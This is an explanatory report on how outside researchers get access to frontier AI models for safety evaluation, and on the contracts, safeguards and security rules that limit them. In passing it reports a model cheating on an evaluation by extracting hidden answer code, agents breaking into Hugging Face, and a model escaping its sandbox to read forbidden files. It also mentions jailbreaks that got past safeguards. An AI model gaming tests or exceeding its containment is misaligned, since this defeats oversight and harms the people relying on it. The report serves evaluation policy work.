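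The Code doesn't say what counts as "appropriate" access or how many evaluators are adequate. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they think match AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they're right, a company could let evaluators do no more than send prompts and read the answers, and still argue that it had complied. No particular researcher can use the Code to demand access.

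It also expects evaluators to have suitable information security and to protect commercial secrets. Like the EU's data access rules, these requirements favour organisations with specialist staff.

### Who gets what

| Route | What the researcher gets | Who can use it | Company control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | Anyone who can pay and accepts the terms | Little |
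| Research credits | The same model at lower cost | Applicants the company selects | Little |
| Fellowship | Pay, a mentor and computing | A small share of applicants | Depends on the programme |
| Negotiated evaluation | Early or less restricted models, sometimes with raw reasoning | Organisations that reach an agreement with the company | Often approval of the text |
| Embedded assessment | Internal records, unreleased models and some contact with staff | A handful of organisations | Redactions |

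There are also verification programmes, which give vetted users a version with fewer safeguards.

Credit schemes are the easiest form of help to get. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program Application* encourages applications from early-stage researchers and people with little money or institutional support, in any country where OpenAI sells API access. It asks for a research plan, a timeline, a budget and any relevant past work, which a student could put together in a day. But OpenAI replies only to successful applicants, so the others aren't told that they were rejected or why.

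In 2025 the programme offered up to $1,000 in credits. At the prices assumed earlier for the hospital notes, that would pay for 25 runs of the 1,000-note test. The credits would run out quickly in a study of AI agents, which can read millions of tokens during one task. An attempt that reads 10 million tokens and writes 400,000 would cost $60, so $1,000 would cover only 16 attempts. Credits don't give a researcher deeper access, because they pay for the same models that customers use.

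Even a fellowship at an AI company may not include access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows programme, which began in 2025, pays people to work full-time on a safety project for several months with a mentor from the company. The advertised terms for the 2026 rounds were $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. But fellows mainly use public interfaces and open-weight models. The fellowship may lead to a job at Anthropic, where the researcher would get internal access but would no longer be an outsider.

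### The terms of a negotiated evaluation

A negotiated agreement can give outside researchers more than access to a model. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also provided its own benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, and information about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

METR needed this extra information because its main test gave no clear result. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither number reliable, so it relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to conclude that the model was not far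 beyond other leading models at software and research.

OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

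OpenAI's standard terms define confidential information broadly. In contract excerpts that the company published in November 2025, this includes anything an evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased model. Evaluators need written approval before publishing. The contract terms are also confidential, which makes negotiation harder for newcomers because they can't find out what earlier evaluators managed to change. The published excerpts help with this.

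OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or API credits, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline, which protects their reputation for independence, but only organisations with other funding can afford to do this.

Companies have good reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could leak ways around the safeguards or work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

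Evaluators also need some privacy from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation can be hard to trust without it. A company that can read the test questions could train its next model to pass them. OpenAI has sometimes agreed not to keep evaluators' data, which reduces that risk.

Negotiated access can also cover a whole company rather than one model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. Each received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

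### Why evaluators want to work inside AI companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen during that period. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Apollo says no test of the final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

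Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company monitors every place where staff use it. To check that, an evaluator needs to see company records and talk to employees. An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who gets this kind of access inside an AI company.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter on how this should work. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets five conditions:

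1. Evaluators must be independent and keep editorial control. An AI company can't own them, give them significant other business or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact sensitive information, but only for a limited time.
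4. Companies must not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive a dispute.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior staff who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with relevant employees.

These conditions are sensible, but some of the people who set them also stand to benefit from them. METR is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum coalition, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), and staff from Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter. All three organisations have since worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on the new arrangements. Independent researchers gain little from the five conditions, although the letter also asks companies to give them broader access in other ways.

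OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor discloses them. A delay is reasonable when an assessor finds a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but much harder to justify when the assessor finds that the company broke a promise.

### OpenAI's four assessors

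On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

| Assessor | Task | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
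| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

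The assessors can see far more than METR could in June. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what it may provide, which includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But each organisation gets only what OpenAI thinks its task requires.

Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

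These rules could easily discourage an employee from reporting a problem privately. They also prevent assessors from publishing an employee's casual or mistaken remark as fact, but the confirmation rule would do that even without an approved list.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions.

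Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This limit is serious because Apollo's main argument for embedding was that dangerous failures may happen before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

Critics say that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise"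 that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right that the pilots fall short of what was promised. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Even so, the pilots are a clear improvement on the terms METR had in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked a conclusion. Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says that it falls short of Altman's commitment.

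### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what the open letter asked for. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

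Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR published an assessment of Anthropic three weeks after the announcement. NPR reported that the finding that Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development alarmed some researchers and led to calls for new regulation. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can evidently still publish uncomfortable findings about it. But this was one report, and Anthropic might have minded more if METR had found evidence that it had broken a safety commitment.

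Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), an amount no nonprofit evaluator could match.

Accenture fits the letter's conditions badly. In December 2025, it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell services based on Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has an obvious reason to be lenient, because a harsh evaluation could put its other business with Anthropic at risk.

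### Research without permission

Researchers without an agreement can still test released models, but doing so may break the company's terms. A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the company's automated systems can't distinguish the test from a real attempt.

The company may then suspend the account. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post summarising a 2024 paper by Longpre and 22 co-authors, notes that companies often don't explain their enforcement policies or offer a formal appeal. A suspension can also stop the researcher's other projects on that account. A university laboratory may have other accounts and a contact at the company, but an independent researcher probably has neither.

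Legal action is less likely but would be much more damaging. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which a company could read broadly enough to cover ordinary safety testing. In the US, researchers also worry about laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protections. They asked for an exemption from the copyright law, but the government refused in October 2024. Even a researcher who would win in court might not be able to afford the case.

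Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. To keep out people posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits vet applicants, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension, so that it would no longer choose its own critics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* describes these protections, and Longpre and colleagues published an open letter supporting them.

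Many companies already protected people who looked for conventional security flaws, but not those who studied bias or dangerous advice. Nearly a year after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Two developments since then have helped. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against external evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not endangering the public and disclosing flaws responsibly. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs schemes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. But a student who tests a chatbot without contacting the company may not count as an evaluator under the Code, and HackerOne's safe harbour applies only where a company has adopted it.

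Companies have been more willing to authorise particular tests. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that defeated all of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards in a ten-question test. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. They then had permission to attack the model, but OpenAI decided what they tested and controlled what they could say about the results.

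### Skill, connections or capacity?

The chosen organisations are skilled. METR has measured models' abilities for years, and Apollo specialises in testing for the kind of deception that OpenAI asked it to look for. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with expertise in frontier models who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

But nearly all of them also had an existing relationship with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its pilot builds on earlier joint work with OpenAI. METR had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring, and had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got laptops there. A company can reasonably prefer people who have already kept its secrets, but a new organisation can't build that record until some company gives it access.

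Some outside evaluators also have personal or financial ties to AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. A contributor to METR's risk report had recently left OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's main competitor.

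Bak-Coleman blames weak standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's disclosure checklist, AEF-1, covers whether evaluators currently work for the company, but not whether they recently did or are about to. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous four years.

These ties are a good reason for stricter disclosure, but they don't prove that connections decided who was selected. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them learned at AI companies, so we would expect many of the same ties even if the companies had chosen purely on skill.

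An organisation's capacity to comply also matters, at least for embedded work. Assuming each person costs $200,000 a year, a six-person team costs $400,000 for four months. A three-person nonprofit couldn't supply the people or the money. Transluce is committing staff for six weeks without payment from OpenAI, in addition to the time it spent negotiating the terms. An organisation also needs staff whom OpenAI will approve and somebody who can challenge a redaction.

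No one can tell how much each factor matters, because the companies haven't published who applied, who they rejected and why. With those records, it would be easy to check whether skilled newcomers lose out to researchers the companies already know. The criteria that the EU Code requires companies to publish would help if they were specific enough to explain a rejection.

Companies have good reasons to give deeper access to only a few organisations at first. Each extra team adds to the risk that secrets leak and takes up the time of the company's safety staff, who have to answer questions and review drafts. Charnock and colleagues think common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce this work, but the companies are still developing both. A mistake by one of the first assessors could also give companies an excuse to end deeper access altogether.

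That argument applies to desks and laptops inside the company, but it's much weaker for stable model versions, word probabilities and protection from suspension. A company only has to build a research API or write a safe-harbour policy once, and hundreds of small teams could then use it without negotiating.

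## What do security rules for frontier models demand of outside researchers?

Security rules require outside researchers to prove who they are, protect what they receive and quickly report dangerous findings. A five-person team can meet some of these demands for a few hundred dollars, but others would take a lot of its time. In 2026, AI companies and the US government also limited what researchers could do with the most capable models. By December, vetted people could get models with fewer safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but there seemed to be no equivalent for AI safety research.

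### What could go wrong

Hurel and colleagues based their framework on interviews and three workshops in late 2025, with 39 experts in total, some from AI companies. The framework covers only closed models and rates several risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
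|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Someone who can only send prompts can still steal part of a model's value through distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers. The ability to change a model is the most dangerous kind of access, because an attacker could add a hidden flaw that affects everyone who uses the model later.

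The last row matters for small teams because even a team with no special access can produce something it needs to protect. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals, even if the team found them all through the public interface.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement, and they don't measure how often evaluators cause leaks. Most of the incidents in the report were unrelated to outside evaluation. The matrix is a good checklist for deciding what to protect, but a company can't use it to determine whether a particular team is too risky to work with.

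The report also suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls. It assigns all the technical controls to the developer and nearly all the others to the developer and evaluator jointly. It assigns none to the evaluator alone. The list has no entry for tampering with the model. The closest measure, fine-tuning in an isolated environment, appears under safeguard bypasses.

### Three controls for a five-person team

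Sharing responsibility doesn't mean splitting the bill. The costs below are rough assumptions, since Hurel and colleagues don't estimate any.

Hardware security keys are the easiest control. Staff need these small devices to log in, so a stolen password isn't enough. Two keys each for five people, at $50 a key, would cost $500. The same entry in the report recommends "least privilege", which means people can open only the files their job requires. That's harder for a small team, because the person who writes the tests may also run them, read the results and write up the findings.

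A security assessment before access begins would cost far more. Suppose an outside assessor charges $15,000, and an employee paid $200,000 a year spends four weeks writing policies, listing devices and fixing problems. The total would be about $30,000, whether the team then ran one evaluation or ten. If three AI companies each insisted on their own assessment, the team could pay most of that three times. Hurel and colleagues recommend joint security standards, which would help small teams a lot if every company accepted the same assessment.

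The third control requires researchers to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours of discovering them. If the limit were 24 hours and automated tests ran over weekends, somebody would always have to be available to check the results. Each member of a five-person team would be on call for about ten weeks a year, compared with one week in a team of 50. The team would also need someone who could recognise a dangerous result, which is difficult in biology without a biologist.

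Hurel and colleagues list liability waivers and safe harbours for good-faith research alongside this deadline. A small team that can't afford a lawsuit should probably insist on getting both in the same contract.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of trusted partners, mainly for defending important software against hackers.

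Fable 5 used safety classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also admitted that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests, and that for the time being they would divert most questions about biology and chemistry.

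Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing frontier AI models, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. It was worried about helping other developers build equally powerful models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports an immediate outcry. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticizes the visible filters for hacking and biology less harshly, describing them as frustrating but consistent, and identifies the AI development safeguards as the damaging part.

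Hidden safeguards are especially bad for safety research because they can distort measurements. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 AI development tasks to Fable 5 to test whether it could speed up that work. If Anthropic secretly weakened the answers to 30 of them, the evaluator would conclude that the model was less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. With visible safeguards, the evaluator would at least know that 30 tasks had produced no valid result.

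Anthropic backed down within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that these requests, too, now go to an Opus model, with a notice. By default, the API returns a refusal with a category label, so researchers can count how many of their tests the classifiers blocked.

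But the restriction itself remained. Anthropic says the restriction targets work such as building the systems that train large models, and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. That may well be true, but evaluators who test whether AI can automate AI development need to ask for this kind of work.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the US. It couldn't check everyone's nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for all users.

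Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. This is the company's own account of a dispute about its product, but if it's right, the order did little for security, because people could get the same help from other models.

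The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only for a set of US organisations. A researcher on a six-month fellowship would have lost access to Fable 5 for about a tenth of that time.

If the government had kept the controls and Anthropic had found a way to check nationality, some research teams would have been affected much more than others. A five-person team with two foreign members would have lost 40% of the people who could use the model, and spending more on compliance wouldn't have helped. A large institution could have moved US citizens onto the project, but if the rule also covered the model's answers, it would have had to keep those from everyone else.

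The return came with a new classifier trained by Anthropic. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are a large part of most empirical AI safety research.

### Who can use a model with fewer safeguards?

Anthropic has since loosened Fable's safeguards. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said there would be 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities.

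The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms they are still the same underlying model. People must go through a verification programme to use Mythos, and OpenAI has similar programmes. The table compares these programmes with Anthropic's credit scheme for safety researchers.

| Programme | Who it is for | What it offers |
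|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams and individual security researchers | Fewer cybersecurity safeguards |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Fewer biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Security researchers and teams, with an invitation-only tier | More permissive models for defensive work |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | A less restricted service |
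| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | AI safety researchers | Usually $1,000 in credits |

The credit scheme is the only one of these intended for AI safety research, and it doesn't lift any safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic's standard usage policies still apply. A safety researcher who studies hacking might qualify for one of the cybersecurity programmes, but one who studies deception, or AI that automates AI research, has no obvious place to apply.

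In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test the company's next frontier models before release. The invitation shows that a company can take applications from the field instead of just picking evaluators it already knows, though early access isn't the same as fewer safeguards.

The cybersecurity programme is fairly easy for a small team to apply to. An organisation applies once for all its staff, describes its security work and attests to the controls that its level of access requires. Independent researchers can apply too, which the EU's scheme for private platform data doesn't allow. They need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. But Anthropic currently offers individuals only the "Defense" level of access. OpenAI's life sciences programme is much less open, because a new nonprofit is unlikely to have a service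 agreement.

How much a researcher loses by using Fable instead of Mythos depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards make little difference there. They make a large difference in cybersecurity, where the original Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because Opus often answered in its place. A researcher who tried to measure Fable's hacking ability would have measured its safeguards and an older model instead.

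Anthropic's security rules can also conflict with privacy rules. In June, the company began keeping all prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. It uses this data to detect attacks and says it won't use it to train models. But PhysioNet's rules for the MIMIC hospital records require a provider that doesn't keep the text, so a researcher couldn't have used those records with Fable 5 on the standard terms. Evaluators who want to keep their test questions secret have a similar problem.

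Anthropic plans to solve this by running the safety checks on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Until then, some members of the cybersecurity programme who already had a no-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. This exception helps established customers more than new teams.

Even government evaluators may not get access to every model. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had several sections on the institute's tests, but the institute appears in none of the section headings of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models. This is consistent with the report but doesn't prove it. If the report is true, Anthropic lost a useful critic, because in a short testing period in June the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a method that defeats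 its safeguards on a wide range of requests. Other outside testers, including METR, did examine the 5.1 models.

### How much safety research do the safeguards block?

In July 2026, the post *Model access for third-parties* on the forum LessWrong argued that AI companies' staff might soon have much better models than outside safety researchers do. It ranked safeguards third among five possible causes, behind companies not releasing their best models at all and releasing them late. Its author hadn't seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, and expected identity checks to solve the problem if it arose. But the author thought safeguards might become one of the biggest bottlenecks within 6–12 months.

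Several researchers replied that the problem had already arrived:

- One said that cybersecurity safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their work on AI control, which develops ways to stop an untrustworthy model from doing harm. Even Opus 4.8 had caused trouble, and Fable 5 refused a wider range of requests.
- Someone at METR said that always having to use Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well AI can do AI research.
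- A commenter reported that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the strict AI development classifiers.
- A strategy researcher at the nonprofit Forethought said that Fable had blocked their work fairly often in about five days of use, although they were only reviewing documents and thinking through ideas.

These replies are more convincing than the post on this point, because they describe specific work by people who were using the models. But they don't show how common the problem was, since people whose work went smoothly had little reason to reply and Fable 5 had been available for only a short time. The September changes probably fixed some of the false alarms in biology, which one commenter suspected of causing the strange refusals. The changes may have helped research on AI development less, since the announced reductions were in other subjects.

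The post was mainly about using AI to speed up research. One reply pointed out that researchers who study the models themselves need different things, such as the ability to fine-tune a model or see its internals. A verification programme that only removed the classifiers would solve only part of their problem.

Some well-known evaluators can negotiate an exception to the safeguards, as METR did with OpenAI, and Anthropic gives some outside testers model versions without safety training. Everyone else has to work around the safeguards or use an older or open-weight model.

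Newcomers also struggle to find out what to ask for. In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that METR might reasonably keep any special access secret, because disclosure could attract hackers and lead other organisations to "badger" the companies for the same terms. Others strongly disagreed, arguing that a company could easily ignore a few extra requests and that evaluators should be free to say publicly when they lack the access they need. The critics have the better argument, at least for models that are already public, because secrecy would spare companies a few requests but leave small teams unable to show that an exception was possible.

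### The case for strict rules

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. Someone soon posted the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta couldn't take it back. Today's models are far more capable, so a similar leak now could do much more damage.

In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six biologists, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The test involved only six teams and a beneficial task, but if Mythos 5 can make up for missing expertise in defending crops, it might do the same for someone who wants to attack them. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapons, but was much less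 sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

Evaluators also have to contain the model they're testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents in evaluations run by outside organisations, and a review of testing rules followed. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. One of Anthropic's outside partners, while testing Mythos 5.1, saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

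Hurel and colleagues' May report focuses on people who attack or accidentally expose a model, and only briefly discusses models that misbehave by themselves. Multifactor login and a confidentiality agreement do not stop a model from escaping a badly built sandbox. After the summer's incidents, a company could reasonably ask a team to show that its test environment is isolated and that somebody is monitoring it. A five-person team would probably find this harder than meeting any of the contract's terms.

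These incidents justify strict checks on how a team runs dangerous tests, but not a preference for large organisations. The Hugging Face break-in happened at OpenAI, which has far more security staff than any nonprofit evaluator. The incidents also don't explain why a vetted biologist can use a model with fewer safeguards while an equally vetted AI safety researcher can't. A third verification programme, with extra containment rules for the riskiest tests, would give safety researchers that access without removing any safeguards from the public version.

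### Could secure enclaves replace trust?

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that encrypts data so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In an AI evaluation, the company would load its model into the enclave and the evaluator would load its test questions. Both sides could check which program was running before they sent anything. The program would then release only the results they had agreed on, so the evaluator couldn't copy the model and the company couldn't read the questions.

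OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The pilot showed that the basic method works. But it used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that anyone can download, and questions that weren't sensitive, so neither side had a real secret to protect. It also couldn't show what it would cost to run a frontier model spread over many chips.

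Enclaves are ideal for studies that use a fixed list of questions and automatic scoring. Testing an agent that browses the internet is much harder in an enclave, because each outside connection could leak something. Researchers also often need to read a model's answers to understand why it failed, and a company might refuse to release them. Output checking in trusted research environments creates the same problem.

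An enclave would make some of the other controls less important. A five-person team that never held a copy of the model couldn't lose it, so the company might accept a lighter security assessment. But the enclave wouldn't stop someone from using the results to bypass safeguards, so the company would probably still vet the team and set rules for disclosure.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for providing enclaves. That seems fair, since the developer owns the model and already has the chips, and it would spare each evaluator from building a secure system. The evaluator would still have to write tests that run unattended, agree in advance on what may leave the enclave, and fix errors without seeing the data that caused them. A large evaluator could assign an engineer to this and reuse the work on the next model. A small team would need either a ready-made tool that every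 company accepts or funding for an engineer.

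## Is AI safety research concentrated, and is compliance the cause?

Whether AI safety research is concentrated depends on what you count. A few US companies receive most of the citations, but universities write most of the papers, and a growing share comes from China. The research is more concentrated by topic than by institution. Compliance overhead is unlikely to be the main cause, because research on open-weight models needs few approvals and is concentrated too. Compliance overhead more plausibly helps explain why so few outside researchers study real users or the internals of closed models.

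### Who gets cited and who publishes

Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six US universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. The table gives some of their totals for all generative AI research.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
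|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. They were even more dominant in safety research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any university. But only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than the universities did.

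Strauss and colleagues chose eleven institutions that were already prominent, so their study can't show how much of the field these institutions account for. They left out China, Europe, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR. They also undercounted Meta because they didn't search its website.

Citations are a poor measure of influence on safety, since many people who cite a company's training method just want to build a better product. A single paper can also change the totals. The data omit one OpenAI paper's roughly 13,000 citations, which would raise the company's total by nearly three-quarters.

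A newer count makes the field look much less concentrated. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on LessWrong, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share of accepted papers with that label rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together, the three companies were involved in at most about 10% of the total. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on the post's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. So specialist safety organisations are publishing more each year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth.

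METR, Apollo Research and similar groups usually publish their own reports, so conference papers leave out most of the evaluations that depend on deep access to closed models. The field as a whole can therefore look open in conference papers even though only a handful of organisations do this most restricted work.

### Researchers outside North America and Europe

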